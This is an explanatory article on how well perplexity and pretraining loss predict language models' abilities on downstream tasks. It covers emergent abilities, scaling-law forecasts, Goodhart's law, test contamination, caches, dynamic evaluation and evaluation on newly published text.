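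On a multiple-choice test, the model also has to rate the right answer above every wrong one, so its loss on the right answer can fall without its score rising. Suppose its probability for the right answer doubles from 5% to 10%, while its probability for a tempting wrong answer goes from 8% to 14%. The loss on the right answer falls by 0.69 nats, but the model still chooses wrongly. Clarkson and Robinson found the same problem with speech recognisers. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, even though its loss on the right answers followed a smooth curve throughout training.

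### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size score close to chance and larger ones do well. They called such abilities emergent. If they are right, the larger models' scores can't be predicted from the small models' scores alone.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric often produces the jump, and that the ability was already growing before it. For the 20-token answer, a tester who checks each token separately, given the correct tokens before it, would record 90%, 95% and 99% where strict marking gives 12%, 36% and 82%. At a loss of 0.5 nats per token, if the model gives each correct token the same probability, this tester would find 61% of tokens right, while strict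 marking would find about one answer in 22,000 right.

But more lenient marking doesn't change what people need from the model. A program with one wrong token may not run, so for its user the move from 12% to 82% is a large and fairly sudden change. Somebody who believes in emergence can accept the arithmetic and still say the useful ability arrived abruptly.

The choice of metric also doesn't explain every jump. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) agree that changing the metric sometimes removes the jump, but point to other tasks where it remains "stubbornly emergent", a phrase from Zhao and colleagues.

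The best evidence for such tasks comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. When models shared a training corpus, tokeniser and architecture, those with the same loss got the same scores, even if they differed in size and in how much text they had seen. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then rose. The threshold also appeared with continuous metrics. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists the tasks with a clear threshold as MMLU and C-Eval, which contain exam questions in English and Chinese, and GSM8K and its Chinese version, which contain school mathematics problems.

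A continuous metric can stay flat because a model that knows nothing about a four-option question gives the right option a probability of about 25% on average. That probability should stay about the same while the model learns spelling, grammar or the plots of films, and change when it learns something relevant to the question.

Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an emergent ability as one that appears only in models with lower loss, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the scores of models with higher loss. Because this definition uses loss itself, rather than model size as a proxy for it, it explains why a small model trained for a long time can have an ability that a bigger, less trained one lacks.

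A supporter of Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that some other quantity was improving smoothly below the threshold, such as the model's success at the separate steps of a mathematics problem. This may well be true, but it is hard to refute because there is always another quantity to try, and it helps a forecaster only if somebody can identify the right quantity before the ability appears. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument for long answers that have to match exactly, but tasks that show a threshold even under continuous metrics remain hard to forecast.

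### Evidence that loss tracks test scores

In 2020, Google reported that versions of its chatbot Meena with lower perplexity tended to get better ratings from people, who judged whether the replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. This was an early sign that perplexity tracks something people care about. The result didn't show whether perplexity could rank models from different developers, because it compared only versions of one chatbot.

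In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well a range of models compressed several collections of text, in bits per character, and compared the results with the models' scores on tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and other skills. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rose in a perfectly straight line as bits per character fell. They found correlations of −0.951 on TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions), −0.890 on MMLU, and −0.881 on HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage). On each coding test the correlation was between −0.9 and −1.

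The correlation for MMLU came from general web pages, which are not much like exam questions. It strengthened to −0.930 in a further experiment with textbooks.

These correlations are high, but Huang and colleagues go too far in calling the relationship a universal principle. It can't stay linear everywhere, since no score can exceed 100% and multiple-choice scores level off at chance. Squaring the correlation for HellaSwag shows that compression accounts for about 78% of the variation in scores, so two models with similar compression can still have quite different scores. Clarkson and Robinson found the same with much older models. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) also questions whether the linear relationship extends to code, because earlier work treated code as a branch of natural language despite its strict syntax and formally defined parts.

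A correlation among existing models is a weaker result than a successful prediction. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, attempted predictions. They trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three different collections of text, and worked in two steps. They first fitted a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss. They then converted the predicted loss into an error rate with a second formula, which has the general form

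error = a · exp(cL) + b

where a, b and c are fitted constants. Since perplexity is exp(L), this makes the error a constant plus a multiple of some power of perplexity.

They tried this on two large training runs. One model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for Chinchilla. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the recommended amount. Developers often overtrain small models because a small model is cheaper to run.

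Gadre and colleagues successfully predicted the loss of both models from experiments that used 300 times less compute. Their predictions of error rates also worked, but were for an average over many tasks and needed bigger experiments, which used only 20 times less compute.

### Most individual tasks are less orderly

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined this project's results on each of its 46 tasks. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to follow a formula like the one above. They sorted the other 28 into five groups. On some tasks larger models did worse, and on others scores rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. Some tasks had no trend, some improved so noisily that the trend was of little use, and some showed a sudden jump in scores.

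This doesn't contradict the successful predictions, because in an average over many tasks, a sudden rise on one can offset a decline on another, and the noise partly cancels. The average helps a developer check that a training run is going well, but it is little help in predicting whether the next model will be able to do a particular task.

The 39% probably understates how often scores follow a trend. Many of the models were small, and models that can only guess at a task show no trend on it, even if larger models would. Lourie, Hu and Cho found an example when they compared these results with another project's. The second project's models appeared to show no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend was visible across the wider range of losses in the first project.

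Other differences between the two projects' results are harder to explain. On three of the ten tasks they shared, scores followed different patterns. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one project but followed a smooth curve in the other, even though both trained models on some of the same text. The projects differed in details such as model architecture, the wording of the tasks, and the number of answer choices. MMLU scores improved in both, but with very different amounts of noise. A researcher who finds a smooth trend in one setting therefore can't assume it will appear in another.

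The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups had the same HellaSwag scores at any given loss. When they measured it on a collection of source code, the C4 models scored much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models scored higher at the same loss when it was measured on C4, but lower when it was measured on code.

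The likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 has very little. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily helping it answer questions about everyday life. If two models have the same loss on code but only one trained on much of it, the other has probably learned more about ordinary text. Both measurements are correct, but a researcher could choose whichever favours their preferred dataset.

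### Equal loss on the same training data

These reversals appeared between models that had learned from different text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked what happens when the text stays the same, and tested it by changing one ingredient of training at a time. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model during training, including some from models that other groups had released. For each one they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the right answers to test questions. The checkpoints from a given setup fell along a curve of the form

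L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the setup, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether their checkpoints fell on the old curve or a new one.

Changing the training data moved the curve a long way, and even removing duplicate documents shifted it slightly. Almost every other change Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested made little difference, including changes to the model's size, the amount of text it could process at once, the learning rate and the tokeniser (corrected for by measuring in bits per byte). Llama, a transformer like most current language models, and Mamba, which processes text very differently, fell on nearly the same curves.

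Their results for models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, show how much the data matter. The first loss column gives the average loss over five collections of general text, and the second gives the average loss over five tests.

| Training data | Model | Loss on general text | Loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
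| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two models trained on the Pile predict general text best, but they do far worse on the test answers than the models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Average loss on general text is therefore a poor way to choose between these six models. Most of the gap on test answers comes from MMLU, where the loss of the FineWeb-Edu models is about half that of the Pile models. This is unsurprising, since MMLU is made up of exam questions and the web pages in FineWeb-Edu were selected for their educational content.

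The two architectures are much closer when trained on the same dataset, but not identical. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, the Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 5.27 and the Llama model 5.73, although both had a loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu itself. Mamba also had the lower loss in a slightly smaller pair trained on the same data, 5.42 compared with 5.78, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Among models trained on the other two datasets, neither architecture had a consistent advantage.

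Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention two possible exceptions. Some released models that use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them did not follow the expected curve, though other differences in training might be responsible. Earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues found that building a model gradually, by adding layers based on those of a smaller one, changed how its perplexity translated into accuracy. The tests may also miss differences, since architectures with equal loss can differ in how well they recall details from a long prompt.

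A larger gap in the evidence is that these losses cover only the right answers, while a model's choice also depends on how it rates the wrong ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks at accuracy directly. It calls the idea that equal loss means equal ability the perplexity–capability correspondence. The paper mostly takes this idea from the earlier work, but illustrates it with its own models, which had between 4 million and 268 million parameters, were all trained on FineWeb-Edu, and were tested on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Models of different sizes and randomly chosen architectures fell along the same curve of accuracy against loss, though with noise on some tasks.

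They also used the idea to compare two placements for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. One placement was much harder to tune, but models with equal loss had similar accuracy regardless of placement.

This support is weaker than it may appear, because models this small can do little better than guess on a test such as MMLU, and two models that are guessing will get equal scores whatever their loss. Agreement means more on the easier science questions, where small models do measurably better than chance. These experiments don't show whether the correspondence holds for a model a thousand times larger.

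If loss does determine ability among models trained on the same data, much of the conflict in the evidence is resolved. Each set of training data would have its own curve relating ability to loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* states that this curve can be hard to predict and that ability need not always rise as loss falls. Suppose scores on some task stay at chance until the loss falls to a certain point, and then jump. Every model trained on that data would jump at about the same loss, but nobody could have predicted the jump from models that had not reached that point.

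If the training data is fixed, a researcher can reasonably choose between two architectures by loss. The better one needs less compute to reach any given loss, and therefore less compute to reach the abilities that come with it. The correspondence between loss and ability doesn't help a forecaster, who needs to know the shape of the curve relating them at losses no model has reached. It also doesn't help developers decide which data to train on, a choice that affects ability a great deal.

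Huang and colleagues found strong correlations even though the models' developers had used different data. The models probably varied widely in overall strength, and many developers draw on similar web text, so differences in strength would have outweighed differences in data. The correlation would be less useful for comparing two equally strong models if only one developer had selected educational pages.

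### Models that agree on text and differ inside

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, present what looks like a direct counterexample, in which models with the same training data and almost exactly the same loss differed in ability. They needed models very close to the entropy floor, so they generated artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate. One dataset, generated from a random grammar with a 200-word vocabulary, had a floor of 3.196 nats. Their models filled in a missing word instead of predicting the next one.

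To test models on this dataset, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify hidden features of the grammar from a model's internal activations. With an ordinary model of 235 million parameters, which had a loss of 3.204, the classifier reached 89.9% on one task. The researchers deliberately trained a second model of the same size and design to predict the text well while making its activations as unhelpful as possible for that task. Its loss was 3.206, but the classifier reached only 83.1%.

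The paper also works out the results for a perfect lookup table, which stores the true probability of every word and uses those probabilities as its internal activations. Its loss is 3.196, the lowest possible, but a classifier reading those activations scored only 71.2%. A model can therefore predict text perfectly without representing the structure behind it in a form that a classifier can easily use.

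Sabotage and lookup tables are extreme cases, but normally trained models with similar losses also differed in accuracy. Accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones at almost the same loss. The gap was 6.9 percentage points on the grammar and 2.0 points on more realistic text that another language model had generated.

Liu and colleagues explain this by the flatness of the solution, meaning how little the loss rises when the model's weights change slightly. Even at the entropy floor, each new batch of examples makes small random changes to the weights. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, these changes push the weights towards flatter regions while the loss stays the same. In their experiments, flatter models usually did better. On one task, the ordinary model scored 55.7%, while the sabotaged one, which was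 more than twice as sharp by their measure of curvature, scored 50.2%.

The researchers use strings of opening and closing brackets to illustrate why flatness might help. Each training string has equal numbers of the two kinds, and the model has to restore one hidden bracket. It can count how many more there are of one kind than the other, or it can combine many random features that happen to give the right answer on every training string. Both methods predict perfectly in training, but only counting carries over to strings in which the brackets don't balance. The researchers prove that, for a simple one-layer model, the flattest solution is the one that transfers.

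This disproves the strongest version of the correspondence, that equal loss on equal data guarantees equal ability however the developer trains the model. It doesn't overturn the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who used ordinary training methods and real text, where the models' loss was still well above the entropy floor. The two groups also measured different things. Two models at the floor both give the true probability of every word, so they must give the same answers on the kind of text they trained on. A test based only on their answers to such text could not tell them apart, but a classifier applied to their activations could.

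The finding about model size is harder to reconcile, because it involved no sabotage, and both Mayilvahanan and colleagues and Du and colleagues found that size made no difference at equal loss. The effect of size may appear only when loss is near its floor, or only when researchers look inside the model. The second explanation, if right, could matter in practice, because post-training builds on a model's internal activations, and the experiments that support the correspondence between loss and test scores tested models before that stage.

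## What Goodhart's law means for perplexity

Liu and colleagues separated loss from ability on purpose, whereas Goodhart's law describes an unintended separation caused by people trying to improve the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), quote his claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control purposes. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

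Perplexity is an obvious candidate for Goodhart's law, because pretraining adjusts billions of parameters to lower it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of its effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and pretraining puts an enormous amount into lowering perplexity.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four kinds. Here the proxy is perplexity and the goal is ability at some task.

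Regressional Goodhart happens because no proxy matches its goal exactly. In their simplest model, the proxy M is the goal G plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Choosing the highest M selects partly for a high G and partly for lucky noise, so the winner's G is usually lower than its M suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If a developer trains a hundred models and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity, that model is probably better than average, but it may also have been lucky in the test passages or be unusually good at recalling names that the intended task never needs. This effect occurs with any inexact measure, but someone who knows roughly how noisy the measure is can fairly easily allow for it in advance.

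Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its relationship to the goal is different. Wind speed, for instance, varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. The link between prediction and reading times that Oh and Linzen studied changed in a similar way, reversing around 2022. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be sharp.

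Causal Goodhart happens when somebody changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, though the students have learned nothing more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler case, in which a model trained to score another model's answers may learn that long answers tend to be good. If they are good because informative answers need more room, selecting for length will produce longer answers that are no better. For perplexity, the closest equivalent to altering the grades is switching to a tokeniser that cuts the text into more pieces. Changing the end-of-sentence marker can also lower perplexity. Zeineldeen and colleagues more than halved a model's perplexity this way without affecting the speech recogniser's errors.

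Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A company that wants to top a perplexity ranking has a similar incentive. It can train on the test text or tune its model to the kind of text the ranking uses, and the people relying on the score may not know. If a researcher did either by accident, that would be causal Goodhart.

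### Telling a Goodhart effect from a weak proxy

Perplexity can be a poor guide to ability even without a Goodhart effect. Conversational speech has a lower perplexity than broadcast news but causes more recognition errors, and the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on the Pile predicted general text well but exam answers badly. Nobody had selected the speech or the models for their perplexity, so selection did not cause the mismatch.

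Researchers can test for a Goodhart effect by checking whether the link between perplexity and ability weakens as selection on perplexity gets stronger. They would measure both in models not tuned for perplexity, tuned lightly and tuned heavily, to see whether a given reduction in perplexity still brought as much ability. Clarkson and Robinson came close to this test with their speech recognition models. Perplexity tracked errors closely across the whole set, but tuning mixtures to minimise perplexity did not reduce errors, which counts as a Goodhart effect.

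The test is based on the ability gained because a falling correlation between the proxy and ability is not enough to show Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy is ability plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. The correlation between the proxy and ability is then 0.71 across all models. Among the top 1% by the proxy, it drops to about 0.30 because their proxy scores are so similar. Yet each extra point on the proxy still goes with an average of half a point more ability, and the selected models average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in ability. A researcher who looked only at leading models would find a weak correlation and might wrongly blame Goodhart's law.

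How badly a proxy fails among the top scores depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same formula and finds only a very weak effect when the noise is normal. But if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, because the highest scores come mostly from extreme errors in the measure. A leaked test set could produce such errors in perplexity, because it can lower the loss by more than almost any real improvement.

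### How a better score can hide a worse model

Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens, and ten of them decide whether the answer it contains is right. Model A gives every correct token a probability of 0.50, so its perplexity is 2.00. Model B gives the 990 ordinary tokens 0.52 and the ten decisive ones 0.10. Its loss is

L = 0.99 × 0.654 + 0.01 × 2.303 = 0.670 nats

so its perplexity is about 1.96, better than A's. Yet if the models write by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, A gets all ten decisive tokens right about once in 1,000 attempts and B once in 10 billion. B would keep its lead until its probability for the decisive tokens fell to about 1%.

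This shows only that an average is a weak proxy. It would become a Goodhart effect if optimising perplexity turned models like A into models like B, which could happen in a model with limited capacity. B's small gain on ordinary tokens lowers the total loss over the passage by 39 nats, while its worse predictions of the decisive tokens raise it by only 16, so training would favour B. But most improvements don't require this trade-off, and general improvements also help on the decisive tokens. A researcher who knows which tokens matter can also score them separately, which gives A a perplexity of 2 and B a perplexity of 10.

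A better score can also go with lower accuracy, because perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as on how often it is right. Suppose two models answer questions with two options each. Model C is right 90% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.90. Model D is right 92% of the time but always gives its choice 0.99. Their losses are

C: −0.90 ln 0.90 − 0.10 ln 0.10 = 0.325 nats

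D: −0.92 ln 0.99 − 0.08 ln 0.01 = 0.378 nats

C has the lower loss, although D makes fewer mistakes. Nearly all of D's loss comes from the 8% of questions it gets wrong, where it gives the right answer a probability of only 1%.

A proper scoring rule should give this result, because D assigns its answers 99% probability and is right only 92% of the time. C may well be the better model for someone who uses the probabilities, perhaps to decide which answers a person should check. But anyone who only reads the answers is better off with D, and would choose the wrong model by relying on perplexity. The fault is easy to fix in this case, because adjusting the temperature until D's confidence is 0.92 leaves every answer the same and cuts its loss to 0.279, well below C's.

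### A proof that confident models can fail unnoticed

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) generalise both examples in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Their theorem concerns a simple task in which a model has to copy a string of 0s and 1s.

Suppose there is an endless string of bits, and the model correctly copies the first N bits of it for every N, always giving the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half. Then for any margin ε, however small, and every length beyond a certain point, there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on that string is less than

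−log(1 − γ) + ε

If the model is completely certain about the first string (γ = 0), its log-perplexity on the strings it gets wrong approaches zero, the score of a perfect predictor, as those strings get longer.

The proof uses an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues about transformers. If two inputs have the same length and last symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of their symbols, a transformer gives almost the same output probabilities for both. A single bit is a small enough fraction of a long enough string, so flipping one bit in the string that the model copies well hardly changes its predictions. The model still writes out the original string, which is now wrong in one place. Only that bit has a large loss, so the average loss over the whole string stays low. If the model gives 999 bits a probability of 0.999 each and the flipped bit 0.001, its perplexity is 1.008, compared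 with 1.001 for a perfect copy at the same confidence.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the design of most current language models, in which each prediction depends only on earlier tokens.
- It has "compact" position embeddings, a technical condition on how the model represents the order of its tokens. Most methods in common use meet it.
- The model always writes its most probable symbol.
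- No probability falls below some fixed minimum. Otherwise the loss on one bit could be so large that averaging would not hide it.

Veličković and colleagues calculate log-perplexity by having the model predict each correct bit from what it has written so far, rather than from the correct text as in the ordinary calculation. This should make little difference here, because showing the model the flipped bit would seriously disturb at most one more prediction. If the model samples at random, it could get the altered string right, but the chance that it writes anything other than the original string is at most N(γ + ε). When this bound is small, the model will almost always get the altered string wrong.

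They tested the prediction on a small transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. They compared two strings, one all zeros and the other all zeros except for a final 1. As the strings got longer, their log-perplexities got closer, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to the output.

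The theorem proves that such strings exist, but not that they are common. Changing any one bit produces one, so there are N of them among the 2^N strings of length N. It also doesn't specify how long a text must be before a particular model fails in this way. And it compares one model's scores on two strings, whereas someone choosing a model compares two models on the same text. Still, one symbol can matter as much as the flipped bit in some texts, such as a long contract with one changed digit in an account number.

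### Curves of equal perplexity

Veličković and colleagues treat confidence in the same simplified setting as models C and D, a two-way choice with the same confidence every time. For a model with accuracy a and confidence 1 − γ,

log-perplexity = −a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ

Holding this value fixed while changing the confidence gives a curve of models with the same perplexity. At a confidence of 0.99, a model needs an accuracy of 93.1% to match model C, so model D, at 92%, has a slightly worse perplexity. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that is certain and ever wrong has an infinite loss. For a model that starts out no better than a coin toss, many increases in confidence improve perplexity only if accuracy rises by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

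An underconfident model can have a higher loss than a less accurate one. A model that is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.551 nats. A model that is right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.80 has a loss of 0.500 nats, so it ranks better by loss despite making twice as many mistakes.

To see how often perplexity misleads in practice, the researchers trained a transformer to compute parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of similar length, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities and was also one of the most confident.

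The experiment used one small model, on a task that Veličković and colleagues chose partly because transformers struggle to extend it to longer strings. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run also resemble each other, so the correlations carry less weight than they would with separately trained models. The results still fit a weak proxy better than a Goodhart effect. After thousands of steps of lowering the loss, perplexity was still strongly linked to accuracy on strings like those in training. The link failed on much longer strings, where training had not optimised perplexity. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust perplexity on unfamiliar kinds of text, but little reason to think that training ruins it as a measure. Veličković and colleagues do not propose a replacement for cases where accuracy cannot be measured.

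### Test text in the training data

The most direct way to game perplexity is to train on the test text, and memorising even a little of it can help as much as making the model much larger. By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, making Chinchilla ten times larger would cut its loss by only 2.3%. Memorising 2.3% of a typical test text, with zero loss on those passages, would lower its average loss by the same amount.

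This can happen by accident, because developers train on huge collections of web text that may already contain the test. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) checked for this by sorting test text by date. On one set of texts, Meta's LLaMA and its successor Llama 2 compressed text from October 2017 to January 2020 about equally well. Both models' training data covered that period. LLaMA got sharply worse on text from after its training data ended, while Llama 2 did not get sharply worse until after its own cutoff in September 2022.

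Memorised test text would produce this pattern, but so would new names and events that weren't in the training data. We therefore can't infer from the size of the drop how much of the earlier score came from memorisation. The drop does show that a score on old text can overstate how well a model will handle new text.

### Models that learn during the test

A model can also lower its perplexity by learning from the test text as it reads. Writers repeat themselves. "Tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers, but only 0.0037% of the words in Wikipedia as a whole. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, exploited this with a simple add-on to a trained model. At each word, the add-on stores the model's internal state together with the word that came next. When a similar state comes up later, it raises the probability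 of the words that followed before, and blends the result with the model's own prediction:

p(w) = (1 − λ) p_model(w) + λ p_cache(w)

where λ sets how much weight the cache gets. Without any further training, a cache of 2,000 words cut perplexity on WikiText-2 from 99.3 to 68.9. On the Penn Treebank, a cache cut it from 82.3 to 72.1.

In *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), a cache's effect on WikiText-2 varied widely by word. The biggest gain came from the placeholder for words outside the vocabulary, followed by names such as "Meridian" and "Churchill". The total loss on "Churchill" fell by 849 over 137 appearances, or about 6 each time. The cache made predictions slightly worse on very common words such as "of", "to" and "the".

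Grave and colleagues also tested their cache on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels in which the model has to predict the last word. LAMBADA was meant to test understanding of the wider context, so its designers chose passages that people could complete when they saw the whole passage but not when they saw only the last sentence. The cache cut perplexity on LAMBADA from 4,088 to 138 but raised it from 94 to 129 on a control set. The cache makes words that have already appeared more probable, and the missing word had already appeared in more than 83% of the LAMBADA passages but only 14% of the control passages. Without the control result, the roughly thirtyfold drop in perplexity might have been mistaken for a large improvement in understanding context.

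Dynamic evaluation goes further and changes the model's weights during the test. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, divided the test text into segments of five words. The model predicts a segment, the researchers record its loss, and only then do they adjust the weights to make that segment more likely:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(segment) + λ (θ_trained − θ)

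θ stands for the weights, η sets the size of the adjustment, and the last term moves the weights back towards the values they had at the end of training, so that old adjustments fade. The best version also scales the adjustments separately for each weight. Perplexity fell from 57.7 to 51.1 on the Penn Treebank and from 66.1 to 44.3 on WikiText-2.

Krause and colleagues point out that a score from dynamic evaluation is valid, because the model adapts only to words it has already predicted. They are right, and this makes the method very different from training on the test set. The model does predict the text better. But a ranking that mixes adaptive and fixed models compares two different things, and a one-third reduction in perplexity on WikiText-2 doesn't mean the model has become much better at anything except picking up a document's vocabulary and style.

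These add-ons matter less for transformers, whose attention mechanism already lets them look back at earlier words. On WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles, a cache lowered the perplexity of Grave and colleagues' older type of network from 48.7 to 40.8. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) added a cache to a transformer that could also look up similar passages in its training data, and perplexity fell only from 16.12 to 15.79.

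Adapting to the text can also be the purpose of the system. *Mind the Gap* (2021) applied dynamic evaluation to a model trained on documents from before 2018, updating it as it processed newer ones. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) use a method derived from dynamic evaluation to process very long documents with less computation. Their model's attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens, and it stores information from earlier text by updating some of its weights. They also train it beforehand to learn well during use. In a toy experiment, plain dynamic evaluation barely helped a model without attention, but the extra training made it perform almost as well as a model with full attention. At full scale, with 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of context, their model had a slightly lower loss than a transformer with full attention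 and ran 2.7 times faster.

This hardly counts as cheating, since people want models that learn from what they read. But Tandon and colleagues designed their model to compress what it reads and drop many details. As in the example of models A and B, it could have a very low average loss on a long document and still fail to retain the one number a user asks about.

### Testing on new text

The main reply to worries about Goodhart's law is that perplexity is very hard to cheat on text that nobody had seen when the developers finished the model. Because the loss is a proper score, a model can lower its expected loss on such text only by predicting it better. The text has to be new, the score has to be per byte so that the tokeniser doesn't matter, and the model must have no say in which text comes up. (That last condition fails for generative perplexity, where a second model scores text that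 the first one wrote.)

The reply works against some kinds of Goodhart effect and not others:

| Kind | What new text prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Winning through luck on one test set, if researchers score the winner again | Winning through predictive skills that the task doesn't need |
| Extremal | Nothing | A different relationship at losses that no model has yet reached |
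| Causal | Accidental leaks of the test text | Better prediction from changes that don't help with the task, such as training on more news |
| Adversarial | Deliberate training on the test text | A company specialising in the kind of text that a ranking uses |

Perplexity on new text is therefore a reliable measure of how well a model predicts text, but using new text cannot make prediction a reliable measure of ability. Most of what remains in the last column concerns this link between prediction and ability.

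Tan, Li and Shen (*Uncheatable Eval*, 2026) ran a test of this sort on 80 models that had not been through post-training. They collected 7,000 samples of text published in July 2026, 500 in each of 14 categories, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code. They report a compression rate, which is the compressed size of the text as a percentage of its original size. A byte is 8 bits, so a rate of 10% equals 0.8 bits per byte. The largest Gemma 4 model had a rate of 9.17% on English fiction, or 0.73 bits per byte, which is near the bottom of Shannon's range for English.

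Models that compressed the scientific papers and code better still tended to score higher on the MMLU exam questions, with a rank correlation of −0.884. In 2024, Huang and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.890 between MMLU scores and compression of web text. If optimising the loss were steadily weakening its link with ability, the correlation should have weakened after two more years of it, and it doesn't seem to have. This is only a rough test for a Goodhart effect, because the two studies used different texts and different kinds of correlation. Tan and colleagues also found that model size alone accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression across all the text, so much of the correlation may exist only because bigger models are better at both compression and MMLU.

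Between models of similar size, the choice of text matters a great deal. Four of the 80 models show this, with lower rates being better:

| Model | News | English fiction | Mathematics papers | C++ code | All 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.23% | 10.18% | 7.47% | 4.66% | 7.59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.01% | 9.89% | 6.36% | 3.94% | 6.79% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.61% | 10.21% | 6.15% | 3.63% | 6.80% |
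| Qwen3.5 9B | 8.60% | 10.15% | 6.06% | 3.65% | 6.59% |

Llama 2, whose training data ended in September 2022, predicted news from July 2026 better than Qwen3.5, a larger model from February 2026. Llama 2 was far worse at predicting mathematics and code. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 performed almost equally overall, but each was clearly better on different kinds of text. These differences can arise without cheating, and a buyer who wanted a programming assistant would still choose badly by relying on the news scores.

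Tan and colleagues found the same pattern across all 80 models when they compared how well each model did on each kind of text with what its overall score would predict. Models that did unexpectedly well on scientific papers usually did so on code too, with a correlation of 0.838, and news and fiction were almost as closely correlated. The correlation between news and code was −0.015, so doing unexpectedly well on one didn't predict doing so on the other.

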